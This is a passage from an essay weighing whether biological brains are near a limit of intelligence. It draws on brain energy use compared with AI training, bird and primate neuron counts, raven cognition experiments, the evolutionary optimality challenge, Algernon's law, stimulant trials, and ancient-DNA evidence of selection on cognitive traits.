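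Brains have a much clearer advantage in learning. *Looking to the brain to improve energy efficiency of AI* (Toyoizumi, Lau and colleagues, 2026) states that brains use orders of magnitude less energy than AI for learning and adaptation over a lifetime. A brain uses about 3.5 megawatt-hours in its first 20 years. Meta reported that training its largest Llama 3.1 model in 2024 took about 31 million chip-hours on 700-watt chips. That is about 21,600 megawatt-hours, enough to power some 6,000 brains from birth to age 20. However, Meta can copy the trained model without repeating the training, while each person has to learn from scratch.

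For many purposes, the cost of electricity matters little. A machine that needed 1,000 times as much power as a brain would use 20 kilowatts, which costs about $2 an hour at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. So even if Cannell were right that nobody can build a computer much more efficient than the brain, companies could still afford to run less efficient ones. Energy use matters more for a robot that has to carry its own battery.

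### Speed and size

Neurons fire at most about 1,000 times a second, and the fastest nerve fibres carry signals at about 100 metres per second. Computer chips switch about a billion times a second, and their signals travel at roughly half the speed of light. The brain is about a million times slower in both respects.

Cannell thinks this slowness is a sensible use of limited power. With a fixed amount of power, a designer can build a small memory that works quickly or a huge one that works slowly, and an animal that learns throughout its life benefits from the huge one. The brain also recognises objects in few steps. People can recognise an object in a tenth of a second to a second, and each step from one group of neurons to the next takes about ten milliseconds, so the whole process takes perhaps 10 to 100 steps. This is good evidence that the visual system has few unnecessary steps, although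 it may still use more neurons than it needs.

Engineers can give a computer far more power than the brain uses. By Cannell's own figures, a computer as efficient as the brain but 1,000 times faster would use about 10 kilowatts instead of 10 watts. No animal could supply that much power or get rid of the heat, but a data centre can do both. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, the computer could do a year of a brain's thinking in under nine hours for less than $10. Its speed would give it an enormous advantage over a brain, even though it used the same energy per thought.

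Cannell also estimates that the brain is at most 100 times wider than its parts require, and more likely ten times. He explains the extra size partly by the need for cooling, and calculates that a brain a tenth as wide with the same power would reach about 1,180 kelvins. But his formula applies to an object that loses heat only by radiation, and critics in the contest pointed out that blood cools the brain, as fans and liquids cool chips.

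Neurons may have less room to shrink. Scientific American's *Faster, Smaller, Better* reports that axons, the fibres that carry a neuron's outgoing signals, may already be at or close to their physical limit. In a very thin axon, a single ion channel that opens by chance can set off a false signal. This limit would not apply to metal wires. Brains can also still differ in how tightly they pack their neurons, since some birds have far more neurons per gram than primates do.

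### How well the brain learns

Adding the numbers from 1 to 100 one at a time takes 99 additions. Someone who notices that they form 50 pairs, each adding up to 101, needs only one multiplication. The second method takes a fraction of the energy, although each synaptic event uses the same amount in both. No calculation about synapses or wires could reveal this shortcut. *Brain Efficiency* explicitly leaves out algorithms of this kind, which people learn or invent. It does discuss how much data brains need in order to learn, but here Cannell has to rely on comparisons with AI instead of physical limits.

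People learn language from far less data than machines do. By a common estimate, a 13-year-old has heard fewer than 100 million words. In 2025 Alibaba trained its Qwen3 models on about 36 trillion tokens, which are words or parts of words, or more than 200,000 times as much text. This comparison somewhat overstates the child's advantage, because the models learn more than a hundred languages and far more facts. Children also learn from what they see and touch, and Cannell estimates that a person takes in about 1,000 times as many bits in a lifetime as the training text of GPT-3, a language model from 2020, contained. But children born blind learn to speak without the images that make up most of his estimate.

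Cannell's own comparison makes the gap look smaller. He credits an older person with about 10 billion words, which is five a second for 64 years with no time for sleep or silence. He adds that these can be counted as moments of perception of any kind, which is more reasonable but no longer compares words with words.

Cannell argues that AI has caught up with people in how efficiently it learns some games. A professional Go player might play 40,000 games in ten years of training, and he says that AlphaZero reached champion level after about the same number. He bases this on 100,000 updates with 4,000 positions each, which he multiplies to get 4 million positions, and on 100 positions per game. The correct product is 400 million positions, or about 4 million games. Carlsmith reports a similar figure, about 5 million games, for the related program AlphaGo Zero. On these figures, the programs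 needed about 100 times as many games as a person.

The program EfficientZero is a better example for Cannell, because it learned to play Atari video games at a human level from only two hours of play. It made up for the lack of experience by imagining a huge number of moves. Cannell thinks people imagine far fewer moves and learn more from each.

Cannell also points out that the errors of AI systems fall as a power law when engineers add data and computing power, and he thinks brains follow the same kind of law. He takes this as evidence that both are near the best possible way of learning. But two learners can follow the same kind of power law even if one needs 1,000 times as much data as the other to reach any given error rate, so the shared pattern is weak evidence that either is close to a limit.

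People with similar brains learn at very different speeds, which suggests that an average person is some way from any limit. How far a machine could go beyond the best human learners is mostly guesswork. In theory, 30 yes-or-no observations are enough to pick out one of a billion hypotheses, if each observation rules out half the remaining hypotheses. A brute-force learner would have to check all billion hypotheses against the first observation, half a billion against the second, and so on, for a total of about two billion checks. With 60 observations, it could tell apart 10^18 hypotheses, but that is far too many to check one by one. The amount of data a learner needs therefore depends on how well it can find good hypotheses without checking them all.

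## Bird brains and primate brains

The last common ancestor of birds and mammals was a lizard-like animal that lived about 320 million years ago. Its descendants include crows, parrots and apes, which all became unusually clever, though the birds' brains look very different from the apes'. In Quanta Magazine's *Intelligence Evolved at Least Twice in Vertebrate Animals* (2025), the neuroscientist Onur Güntürkün asks how a bird with a 10-gram brain can do much the same as a chimpanzee with a 400-gram brain. If evolution had converged on one best design for intelligence, these two groups should show signs of it.

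### Counting neurons by dissolving the brain

Researchers used to estimate the number of neurons in a brain by counting them in thin slices and multiplying, which takes a long time for a large brain. In 2005 Suzana Herculano-Houzel and Roberto Lent introduced a faster method, the isotropic fractionator. A researcher grinds brain tissue in detergent, which dissolves the cells but leaves their nuclei intact. Shaking spreads the nuclei evenly through the liquid, so a small drop is a fair sample. One stain makes every nucleus glow under a microscope, and a second marks only the nuclei of neurons.

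Suppose the tissue makes 50 millilitres of liquid, and each 0.0001-millilitre drop contains 200 nuclei on average. The tissue would have had 100 million cells. If the second stain marks 60% of the nuclei, 60 million of those cells were neurons.

The method assumes that every cell has exactly one nucleus and that no nuclei are lost. A few kinds of neuron don't take the second stain, but *Dogs Have the Most Neurons, Though Not the Largest Brain* reports that they are too rare to affect the totals, and that the results agree with careful counts from slices. The detergent destroys every connection between neurons, so the method cannot measure how a brain is wired.

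### Twice as many neurons per gram

Olkowicz, Kocourek and colleagues (2016) used this method on 28 species of bird in *Birds have primate-like numbers of neurons in the forebrain*. The brains of parrots and songbirds (which include crows and ravens) had on average twice as many neurons as primate brains of the same mass. They had four times as many as rodent brains, according to Lewis (2016) in *Bird Brains Have Numerous Neurons*.

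The difference is greatest in the pallium, the upper part of the forebrain, which in mammals includes the cerebral cortex. These are approximate counts for two of the birds and three primates:

| Species | Brain mass | Neurons in the brain | Neurons in the pallium or cortex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raven | 14 g | 2.2 billion | 1.2 billion |
| Blue-and-yellow macaw | 21 g | 3.1 billion | 1.9 billion |
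| Capuchin monkey | 52 g | 3.7 billion | 1.1 billion |
| Rhesus macaque | 87 g | 6.4 billion | 1.7 billion |
| Human | 1,500 g | 86 billion | 16 billion |

The macaw has more neurons in its pallium than the macaque has in its cortex, although its whole brain weighs a quarter as much. Most of a monkey's neurons are in the cerebellum, which helps coordinate movement. *Parrots have evolved a primate-like telencephalic-midbrain-cerebellar circuit* reports that parrots have 1.6 neurons in the pallium for each one in the cerebellum, while mammals have 0.26.

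The usual explanation for the dense packing is flight, since a lighter head saves energy in the air. If so, birds faced a selection pressure for compact brains that monkeys did not.

### The human brain as a large primate brain

Herculano-Houzel has also found that brain mass increases with the number of neurons at different rates in different groups of mammals. A rodent species with ten times as many neurons as another has a brain nearly 40 times as heavy, because its neurons are larger too. In primates, a brain with ten times as many neurons is only about ten times as heavy. The human brain, at 1.5 kg, has about as many neurons as the primate rule predicts. A rodent brain with the same number, 86 billion, would weigh more than 30 kg.

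*Brain scaling in mammalian evolution* concludes that the human brain is extraordinary among primate brains only in its total number of neurons, which is about three times that of a gorilla or an orangutan. The estimate of 86 billion neurons in the human brain comes from the brains of four men, and Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, argues that the evidence allows anything from 61 to 99 billion. Even 61 billion would be about twice a gorilla's total.

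Birds show that neurons can be packed more tightly than they are in primates, at least in small brains. It is less clear that a brain with as many neurons as ours could be much more compact. Density falls as songbird brains get larger, from about 340 million neurons per gram in a zebra finch to about 155 million in a raven. If it kept falling at that rate, a songbird with 86 billion neurons, about as many as a human has, would need a brain of roughly 1.6 kg, slightly heavier than ours. Density falls more slowly in parrots, and the same calculation gives them a brain of well under a kilogram. Both estimates are very rough because they extrapolate far beyond any living bird.

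Neurons per gram may also be a poor measure of what a gram of brain can do. *Neural Processes Underlying Tool Use in Humans, Macaques, and Corvids* suggests that birds need more neurons for the same computation because their neurons lack the long fibres that connect distant parts of a mammal's cortex. We have to look at what ravens can do to find out whether a raven's brain does a lot for its size.

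### Ravens that seem to plan

In 2017 Can Kabadayi and Mathias Osvath reported an experiment on planning. They taught ravens to open a box of food with a stone tool, and later showed them the box without the tool, then took the box away. An hour later, the ravens could choose one object from a tray that held the tool and several useless objects. The researchers brought the box back 15 minutes after that. The ravens picked the tool about four times in five, far more often than by chance. They did about as well with a token they could trade for food, even when they had to keep it overnight. Great apes had passed similar tests.

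The simulations in *What can associative learning do for planning?* produced much the same results without any planning. The simulated animals learned to value whatever had led to food. During training, the tool and the token had repeatedly earned the ravens food, and the other objects never had. A raven might therefore pick the tool because it had become attractive, without thinking about the box. The simulations also reproduced the great apes' results. If the criticism is right, it lowers our estimate of both groups' ability to plan and leaves them roughly level.

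A better test would offer an animal two tools that had both earned it food, only one of which would fit the box it would face next. In 2020, Markus Boeckle and colleagues ran a similar test with New Caledonian crows, which make and use tools in the wild. The crows saw one of two devices, chose among five objects five minutes later, and got access to the device ten minutes after that. They tended to choose the tool that worked on that device and ignore one that had worked on the other. Simple attraction to a rewarded object cannot explain this, although the crows might have learned to link the sight of each device with its tool.

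New Caledonian crows can also use a short stick to fetch a longer one, then use that to reach food. Some writers had treated this as evidence of reasoning by analogy. *Cognitive Processes Associated with Sequential Tool Use in New Caledonian Crows* rejects that conclusion, because a chain of simpler learned steps might be enough. But the crows' mistakes did not fit random probing for tools and food either. *Macphail's Null Hypothesis of Vertebrate Intelligence* addresses whether birds solve problems only by learning from rewards. It points out that chicks with no relevant experience will walk away from something they want in order to get around a barrier.

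The broadest comparison is *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* (Pika, Sima and colleagues, 2020). Eight young ravens took tests first designed for primates, covering areas including quantities, cause and effect, and communication. By four months, the ravens did about as well as chimpanzees and orangutans on most of the tests, though not on those of spatial memory. Eight ravens raised by people may not be typical, but the result is hard to reconcile with the old view that birds act mostly on reflex.

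### Whether neuron counts measure ability

Olkowicz and colleagues suggest that birds owe much of their intelligence to the number of neurons in the pallium. *Recent developments in parrot cognition* cites some supporting evidence, a survey which found that bird species with more of these neurons more often invent new ways to feed.

The total number of neurons in the brain is clearly a bad measure. Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues (2014), in *The elephant brain in numbers*, counted 257 billion neurons in an African elephant, three times the human total, but 97.5% of them were in the cerebellum. Humans have more neurons in the cortex than elephants do, but may not have more than whales. In 2014 another team estimated, by counting in slices, that the long-finned pilot whale has 37 billion neurons in its cortex, more than twice as many as humans have.

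Chimpanzees were not well ahead of ravens on most of Pika and colleagues' tests, even though a chimpanzee has at least six billion neurons in its cortex, about five times as many as a raven has in its pallium. Either the tests are too easy to show the difference in ability, or something other than the number of neurons matters a great deal.

In 2023 Herculano-Houzel estimated from fossil skulls that *Tyrannosaurus rex* had as many forebrain neurons as some monkeys, and proposed that it shared some of their mental abilities. Caspar, Gutiérrez‐Ibáñez and colleagues (2025), in *Endothermy, neuron counts, and other issues*, reply that such counts cannot support conclusions about the minds of dinosaurs. They note that in birds and mammals the number of neurons rises with body mass, so a huge animal may have many neurons without being clever. They also cite studies in which small-brained fish matched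 primates on some tests. EarthSky (2016) reported that Herculano-Houzel herself acknowledged that nobody had firmly established the link between neuron count and intelligence.

### Layers in mammals, clusters in birds

The neocortex, which makes up most of a mammal's cortex, is a sheet with six layers of neurons. Most of a bird's pallium consists of clusters of neurons instead, and the largest group of clusters forms a bulge called the dorsal ventricular ridge. *Conscious birds* describes recent work that also found layers and columns in birds, but only in sensory areas.

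In the 1960s the neuroanatomist Harvey Karten traced the connections in pigeon brains and found a circuit he recognised from mammals. In both groups, one set of neurons receives signals from the eyes or ears through the thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain. These neurons pass the signals to a second set, which combines them, and a third set sends the result to the rest of the brain. The three sets lie in different layers of the same patch of cortex in mammals and in different clusters in birds. Karten concluded that both groups had inherited the circuit from their common ancestor.

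Luis Puelles later reached the opposite conclusion. He found that the neocortex and the bird's ridge grow from different parts of the embryo's pallium, so he thought they had evolved separately. For decades, one camp kept comparing adult brains while the other compared embryos.

### Three papers from 2025

Three papers in the same issue of Science in February 2025 tried to combine the two approaches. For *Evolutionary convergence of sensory circuits in the pallium of amniotes*, Rueda-Alaña, Senovilla-Ganzo and colleagues injected embryos with a chemical that cells build into their DNA when they divide. A neuron that forms just after the injection keeps the chemical, so the team could see when each part of the circuit formed. The neurons that receive signals from the thalamus form first in the chick's ridge, but in a mouse other neurons form before them, and the neurons that combine signals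 form last. A single stem cell in a mouse can produce every type of neuron in the circuit, whereas a chick needs at least two kinds of stem cell in different places.

The team then compared which genes were active in about 3,000 early neurons from each species. The inhibitory neurons, which quieten other neurons, matched well. Of the excitatory neurons, which pass signals on, only one type in the chick clearly resembled any in the mouse, and it lies outside the bird's basic circuit.

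The other two papers found a similar pattern by different methods. Zaremba, Fallahshahroudi and colleagues (2025), in *Developmental origins and evolution of pallial cell types and structures in birds*, mapped cell types across the chicken's pallium and found that chickens share most inhibitory types with mammals, while most excitatory types outside the hippocampus have diverged. They also found that excitatory neurons from two different parts of the chick embryo become more alike as they mature, so a neuron's origin does not always determine what it becomes. Hecker, Kempynck and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancer-driven cell type comparison reveals similarities between the mammalian and bird pallium*, used machine learning to compare the stretches of DNA that switch genes on in each cell type. In some excitatory neurons in birds, these stretches closely resembled those in neurons from the deep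 layers of the mammalian cortex.

Rueda-Alaña and colleagues conclude that the circuits probably evolved separately, but say that their method cannot rule out a common origin. Their conclusion depends on the assumption that an inherited circuit would still develop as it did in the ancestor. The descendants could have kept the ancestor's circuit while changing how embryos build it. The team thinks this unlikely, partly because the circuits of the cerebellum, which birds and mammals did inherit, still develop in the same order in both. Other experts disagree about whether the results support Puelles or Karten. Maria Tosches of Columbia University told Quanta Magazine that Puelles was right, while Güntürkün, who once worked in Karten's laboratory, thought the results fitted Karten's ideas better.

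### Many designs or a shared ceiling

Fernando García-Moreno, who worked on two of the papers, concludes from them that evolution has found "multiple solutions for building complex brains" (quoted in Labroots, 2025). If layers and clusters both work, many other arrangements may work too, including some that no animal has. This reading helps the feasibility argument, since an engineer would not have to find one particular design.

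The same findings can also be read less hopefully, as a sign that there is one best circuit and both lineages have reached its limit. That would explain why they began with different embryonic tissue but arrived at the same three-step circuit and about the same level of ability. Rueda-Alaña and colleagues speculate that the circuits look alike because both evolved under the same demands for efficiency. *Evolutionary Trajectories of Consciousness* lists four "hard-to-replace" features that clever birds and mammals seem to have evolved separately, including a region that works like our prefrontal cortex and a dense supply of dopamine to the areas that combine information.

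The choice between these readings depends partly on whether a brain's design means its layout or its circuitry. Bird and mammal brains differ in layout but have nearly the same circuitry, and nobody knows which has more effect on how well an animal thinks.

Birds and primates both inherited neurons, a pallium, the same inhibitory cells and many of the same genetic switches. Perhaps those parts fit together in only a few useful ways. If so, the resemblance between their brains would reflect a limit on what can be made from vertebrate parts, and that limit would not apply to a machine. Tosches thinks there are few ways to build an intelligent brain "at least within vertebrates", and calls the possibilities outside them "a wild west".

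Similar test scores are also weak evidence that two species have reached a limit on intelligence. If a raven and a chimpanzee both learn to choose the right tool, each is good enough for that task, but either might be capable of much more. The level they share cannot be the most a vertebrate brain can reach, because humans are far beyond it with a brain that follows the ordinary primate rules. If ravens and chimpanzees have both stopped at a limit, it is more likely the point where more intelligence stops being worth the extra food and growing time than the most intelligence a brain can have.

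Octopuses would make a more independent comparison. Their ancestors separated from ours well over 500 million years ago, before either lineage had a complex brain, and octopuses have no pallium. They solve puzzles, unscrew jars and escape from tanks, but researchers have given them few of the tests given to ravens and apes.

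## Why humans did not evolve to be smarter

Human intelligence is far above that of ravens and chimpanzees, but it too may have stopped increasing. Fossil skulls suggest that human brains reached roughly their present size about 300,000 years ago and have not grown since. If the limit argument is right, greater intelligence was either impossible or had disadvantages that outweighed its benefits, and a pill or a few altered genes would be unlikely to raise human intelligence much.

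### The evolutionary optimality challenge

In *The Wisdom of Nature*, Bostrom and Sandberg (2008) pose a question about any proposed enhancement: if it would improve us, why have we not already evolved to be that way? They call this the evolutionary optimality challenge. They compare evolution to a brilliant engineer and give three reasons why a much worse one could still improve on its work. Conditions may have changed since our traits evolved, we may want traits that natural selection did not favor, or we may have tools that were not available to evolution.

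Food supply is their main example of changed conditions. The brain makes up 2% of an adult's weight but uses about 20% of the body's energy, and in newborns it uses about 60%. An adult brain needs roughly 400 kilocalories a day, so one that used 10% more would need an extra 40, less than half a banana provides. Over a year, that equals the energy in about two kilograms of body fat. Needing that much extra food could have killed a hunter-gatherer in a lean year, but most people today would hardly notice it. An intervention that made the brain work harder and use more energy could therefore be worthwhile now, even if natural selection worked against it in the past.

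Bostrom and Sandberg's other example is the birth canal. Walking upright limits the width of the pelvis, so a baby with a larger head was more likely to die at birth and to kill its mother. Caesarean sections have removed much of that danger. But biologists disagree about how much the pelvis matters. In 2012 Holly Dunsworth and colleagues calculated that a pelvis about three centimetres wider would allow babies to be born with as large a share of their adult brain size as newborn chimpanzees. They argued that pregnancy ends when it does because the mother is by then using energy at about twice her resting rate, close to the most that anyone can sustain for months. If they are right, caesareans have removed the less important limit. A newborn's brain is less than a third of its adult size, so a larger adult brain could also come from growing for longer after birth. Bostrom and Sandberg point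 out that a long childhood was much riskier for hunter-gatherers than it is today.

In *The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge*, an updated version of the paper, Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe (2021) use contraceptives to illustrate goals that differ from fitness. Selection would not favour an easy way to switch off fertility, but many people want one. An answer of this kind has to give a plausible account of how the change would have reduced fitness. If a pill improves memory and nobody can think why it would have left our ancestors with fewer children, it may have a harmful effect that nobody has noticed. They give the example of the "Doogie" mice, which geneticists altered to have better memories and which also turned out to be more sensitive to pain.

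Selection has also been unable to do some useful things, such as grow silicon chips in an animal's brain. Sickle-cell disease shows a subtler limit. One copy of the sickle-cell gene protects against malaria, but two copies cause a serious blood disease. Where malaria is common, it would be best for everyone to have exactly one copy, but when two people with one copy have children, on average a quarter of the children inherit two copies and another quarter inherit none. Doctors who screen embryos could choose the ones with a single copy.

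Some improvements have not had time to spread. Bostrom and Sandberg calculate that a mutation with a 0.1% advantage needs 9,200 generations, or 230,000 years, to go from 0.01% of the population to half. They describe the mutation as recessive, meaning it helps only people with two copies, but their figure is right only for a mutation that helps people with one copy. A recessive mutation that rare would at first help one person in 100 million, and would take about 10 million generations to reach half the population, roughly 1,000 times as long as they calculate.

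### Algernon's law

Yudkowsky (1996), in *Algernon's Law*, had already proposed a stricter rule for intelligence: "Any simple major enhancement to human intelligence is a net evolutionary disadvantage." The rule is named after a mouse in Daniel Keyes's story *Flowers for Algernon*, whose intelligence rises sharply after an operation and then collapses. Yudkowsky reasoned that because the human brain expanded so recently, its newest mechanisms should not yet depend on one another in complicated ways, so simple mutations could improve them. Any such mutation that greatly increased intelligence without a serious side effect should already have spread.

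A rough calculation shows why selection is much more likely to find simple improvements. In a population of a million over 200,000 years, or 8,000 generations, with a copying error rate of 10^−8 per base, a particular one-letter mutation would occur about 80 times. If it gave a 1% advantage, each occurrence would have a 2% chance of spreading through the population, so the chance that at least one succeeded would be about 80%. A change that needed two particular letters to mutate at the same time would have less than a one-in-a-million chance of occurring at all.

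Yudkowsky calls his law a tool, like Murphy's law, and suggests ways around it. Engineers could combine several changes that would each be harmful alone. They could strengthen one ability at the expense of others, producing specialists who might have died as hunter-gatherers but could solve problems that nobody else can. They could also reduce boredom and burnout, which he thinks evolved partly to stop people from putting all their effort into projects that do nothing for their genes.

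*What is Algernon's Law?* notes that some people treat the law as strict and others as a loose guideline. The writer Gwern Branwen, who calls it the Algernon argument, finds exceptions in its wording. A small improvement is not "major", a combination of many changes is not "simple", and an evolutionary disadvantage may not be a disadvantage to the person who has it. He expects most supposed smart drugs to fail, but thinks the effective ones may work by making the brain use more energy, which people can now supply.

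One family seems to fit the law closely. In 2007 researchers described relatives with a mutation in the RIMS1 gene who scored unusually high on verbal tests and gradually lost their sight. But a single family is weak evidence, and people going blind may train their verbal memory by relying on it more.

### Stimulants in healthy people

Drugs allow a better test, because researchers can give them to some people and a placebo to others. The psychologist Corneliu Giurgea developed piracetam, the first drug to be called a nootropic, or cognitive enhancer. In the 1970s he said that people would not wait passively for millions of years for evolution to give them a better brain, according to Scientific American's *Smarter on Drugs*. Most of the good trials in healthy people have tested stimulants rather than piracetam.

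In 2020 Carl Roberts and colleagues pooled trials of single doses of three drugs in healthy adults who were not sleep-deprived. The trials measured memory, attention and self-control. Modafinil, a treatment for sleep disorders, improved performance by about 0.12 standard deviations. Methylphenidate, a treatment for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, improved it by about 0.21, and dextroamphetamine had no clear effect. The gains would equal two or three points on an IQ test, where a standard deviation is 15 points, but the trials did not measure general intelligence.

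Stimulants had some drawbacks on harder tasks. In 2017 Andreas Franke and colleagues gave 39 chess players modafinil, methylphenidate, caffeine or a placebo and had them play more than 3,000 timed games against a computer. The drugs made players think longer about each move, so they ran out of time more often. Overall, they scored no better than on the placebo. When the researchers left out the games lost on time, players did better on modafinil and methylphenidate. In 2023 Elizabeth Bowman and colleagues asked 40 people to choose the most valuable set of objects that would fit within a weight limit. On stimulants, people spent longer and tried more combinations, but each attempt improved their selection less. People who did better than average on the placebo tended to do worse than average on the drugs.

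The chess results fit Bostrom and colleagues' suggestion that a drug that shifts the balance of attention towards concentration could help now. They think that hunter-gatherers needed to notice predators at the edge of their vision, whereas office workers need to concentrate on a page for hours. Bostrom and colleagues are more cautious about drugs that replace sleep. Sleep does more than save energy, and until biologists understand what else it does, nobody can be sure what a person loses by sleeping less.

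These trials are consistent with Algernon's law, since the gains were small and came with drawbacks. But they are poor evidence that the brain is near a limit. Intelligence probably depends largely on how billions of neurons connect, and a chemical that reaches the whole brain is unlikely to improve those connections, even if much better ones are possible.

### Why people still differ

Twin studies suggest that people differ in the genes that affect intelligence. If selection had pushed human intelligence to a limit, one might expect everyone to have the best version of each of these genes. In 2010 Claire Haworth and colleagues compared identical twins with fraternal twins in a combined sample of 11,000 pairs, and attributed 41% of the variation in test scores at age nine, and 66% at age seventeen, to genetic differences. Estimates made directly from DNA are usually lower, but still well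 above zero.

One explanation is that each genetic variant affecting intelligence has too small an effect for selection to overcome random drift. In 2018 James Lee and colleagues studied 1.1 million people and found 1,271 variants linked to years of schooling. A typical one was associated with a difference of less than two weeks. Any effect of such a variant on the number of surviving children may well fall below the drift barrier. Another explanation is that new mutations keep appearing, and most of those that affect the brain are probably slightly harmful. Under either explanation, the average person carries thousands of slightly inferior variants that an engineer could in principle replace.

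The variation could also persist because higher intelligence has drawbacks. Perhaps the variants that raise test scores also make people need more food or mature later, so they helped in good times and did harm in bad ones. In that case, replacing the variants that lower scores would bring back those drawbacks. Higher intelligence seems unlikely to do great harm to health, however. Almost every 11-year-old in Scotland took the same intelligence test in 1932. Lawrence Whalley and Ian Deary later traced children from Aberdeen and found that those who had scored 15 points lower were 79% as likely to be alive at 76. Wealth and education explain some of this difference. The result also does not rule out that higher intelligence requires more food, because people in 20th-century Aberdeen rarely starved.

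### A hundred standard deviations

A simple calculation suggests that the room for improvement is enormous. Suppose that intelligence depends on 10,000 independent variants with equal effects, and that each person has a 50% chance of carrying the better version of each. The average person then has 5,000 of the better versions. The standard deviation is √(10,000 × 0.5 × 0.5), or 50. Someone with all 10,000 would be 5,000 above the average, which is

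5,000 / 50 = 100 standard deviations

People carry two copies of each gene, and counting both would raise the figure to 141. In 2014 the physicist Stephen Hsu used a similar calculation to argue that the best possible human genome might produce an IQ above 1,000.

The model assumes the effects add up, as models of additive fitness do. This works fairly well for people alive today, but they cover only a small part of the range. The highest-scoring person among 8 billion would be about 6.3 standard deviations above the mean, with roughly 5,315 of the 10,000 better versions. The curve may look straight between 4,700 and 5,300 better versions and still bend anywhere above that.

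Brain size is one reason to expect that intelligence would not keep rising in proportion to the number of variants that increase it. Bostrom and Sandberg cite a correlation of 0.33 between brain size and cognitive ability, and larger, later studies have found about 0.2. If the genetic correlation is also 0.2, the combination of variants that raised intelligence by 100 standard deviations would raise brain size by 20. Each standard deviation of brain size is roughly 8%, so the brain would be 2.6 times its present size and use about 50 watts. Long before that point, the skull, the blood supply and the mother's body would all need redesigning. Other variants would cause similar problems. A few variants that make neurons slightly easier to excite might speed up learning, while a thousand might cause seizures. Returns may also diminish, as they did for Lenski's bacteria.

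Farm animals suggest that the bend could still come well beyond the range of living people. In 2014 Martin Zuidhof and colleagues raised three strains of meat chicken on the same feed. At eight weeks, a strain unchanged since 1957 averaged 0.9 kg, and one from 2005 averaged 4.2 kg. If the standard deviation in 1957 was about a tenth of the average, breeders had raised the average by more than 30 of those standard deviations in half a century. But modern meat chickens often have leg and heart problems, and farmers have to restrict the diet of the breeding birds to keep them healthy and fertile. Much heavier birds were possible, even though the extra weight was clearly a disadvantage except to farmers. Intelligence may respond differently from weight, because it depends on more parts of the body working together.

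### Ancient DNA and test scores

Geneticists can now check whether selection was still acting on these variants in recent millennia. *Ancient DNA reveals pervasive directional selection across West Eurasia* (Akbari, Perry and colleagues, 2026) analysed DNA from 15,836 people who lived in Europe and the Near East over the past 18,000 years, and from 6,438 modern people. David Reich, one of the senior researchers, says in the Broad Institute's *Massive ancient-DNA study reveals natural selection has accelerated in recent human evolution* that the paper doubles the size of the ancient human DNA literature.

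The team calculated polygenic scores, which add up a person's variants and weight each by its association with a trait in people alive today. They tested whether the date someone lived helped predict the score, after allowing for ancestry. The score for performance on intelligence tests rose by 0.74 standard deviations over 10,000 years, give or take 0.12. Scores for years of schooling and household income rose by 0.63 and 1.12. Most of the increase happened before about 2,000 years ago. The team found no trend in variants linked to brain volume.

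In the model with 10,000 variants, such selection would act only weakly on each variant, so it could raise the average and still leave nearly all the variation in place. After a rise of 0.74 standard deviations, the average person has 5,037 of the better versions instead of 5,000, and the share of people with the better version of a typical variant has gone from 50% to 50.37%. Over 400 generations, this requires an advantage of only about 0.004% per variant, which would be below the drift barrier in a population with an effective size of 10,000. At that rate, the better version of a typical variant would take some three million years to reach 99% of the population.

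Some earlier claims of this kind turned out to be wrong. In 2005 geneticists reported that new versions of two genes involved in brain growth had spread rapidly in recent millennia. By 2007 a team that included some of them had found no link between the new versions and intelligence, but Bostrom and colleagues still cited the 2005 reports in 2021. The geneticist Sasha Gusev describes a larger failure in *How population stratification led to a decade of sensationally false genetic findings*. For years, researchers believed that selection had made northern Europeans taller. In 2019 two teams showed that most or all of the evidence came from population stratification. If people in one region are taller for any reason, every variant common there will seem to add a little height, and adding up thousands of these small errors produces a convincing but false trend.

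Akbari and colleagues took several steps to avoid the same mistake. Height showed an overwhelming trend before they corrected for ancestry and none afterward. They also recalculated the schooling score with associations measured in East Asia, where patterns of ancestry are unrelated to those of ancient Europe, and the trend remained. They then used associations measured within families, which stratification cannot distort. The schooling score still rose, but the evidence was much weaker. If there were no real trend, each of the three within-family tests would give a result that strong about 2 or 3% of the time. They used schooling for these checks because it had more data, so the checks support the result for intelligence tests only indirectly.

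A real trend in the score need not mean that people became more intelligent, or that selection favoured intelligence. For most of the period, nobody took intelligence tests or went to school. Many of the variants that raise these scores today also lower the risk of traits related to type 2 diabetes, so selection may have been acting on metabolism as people changed their diet. The team could not tell whether the schooling variants had spread because of their link with cognitive ability or with other things that keep people at school, such as persistence. The trend can also reverse under different conditions, as in 20th-century Iceland, where people with higher schooling scores had fewer children. The environment can also have much larger effects than these variants. Average scores on intelligence tests rose by nearly two standard deviations during the 20th century, far too quickly for selection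 to be the cause.

The study followed one part of the world through time, so it is not evidence of genetic differences in intelligence between living populations.

The most important finding for the limit argument may be that selection often changed direction or strength. In *How human evolution has been speeding up*, the anthropologist John Hawks says the study confirms a model that he and his colleagues proposed almost 20 years earlier, in which recent human evolution accelerated. About two-thirds of the favoured variants had existed for far longer than selection could have been favouring them at the measured rate. They had not spread through the population earlier, presumably because they became useful only when people's lives changed. If the same is true of variants that affect thinking, their rarity in the past is no evidence that they would be harmful now.

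### When the challenge proves too much

The philosophers Russell Powell and Allen Buchanan have objected that the challenge assumes organisms are close to optimal. Bostrom and colleagues reply that this assumption would only make the challenge too strict. If someone overestimates evolution and a proposal still passes, they have more reason to trust it. This is a fair defence of the proposals that pass, but wrongly rejecting a proposal also does harm when it leads people to give up a good treatment.

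The challenge may also be too easy to pass. It requires a plausible explanation of why selection did not produce the improvement, and Gould and Lewontin complained that biologists can always think of one. Scarce food could explain the absence of almost any improvement to the brain. An explanation is much more useful if someone can test it. For example, if a drug is supposed to work by making the brain use more fuel, researchers can measure whether people who take it burn more calories.

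The challenge was a good guide to treating appetite. Bostrom and colleagues argued that our ancestors needed to crave calories and store fat, that people with reliable food do not, and that a fairly simple treatment for obesity might therefore exist. They admitted they could not explain why so few obesity treatments had worked. In a trial published in 2021, people who took semaglutide, a long-lasting imitation of a gut hormone, lost about 15% of their weight in 68 weeks, compared with about 2% on a placebo. The body could easily have evolved to make more of the natural hormone, but hunter-gatherers with less appetite would have been more likely to starve.

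The challenge is most useful for simple changes that a body could have made by itself, such as producing more of a natural brain chemical. Mutations that do this must have occurred many times. A customer therefore has good reason to doubt a company's claim that such a change would improve memory without any drawback and would have helped a hunter-gatherer just as much.

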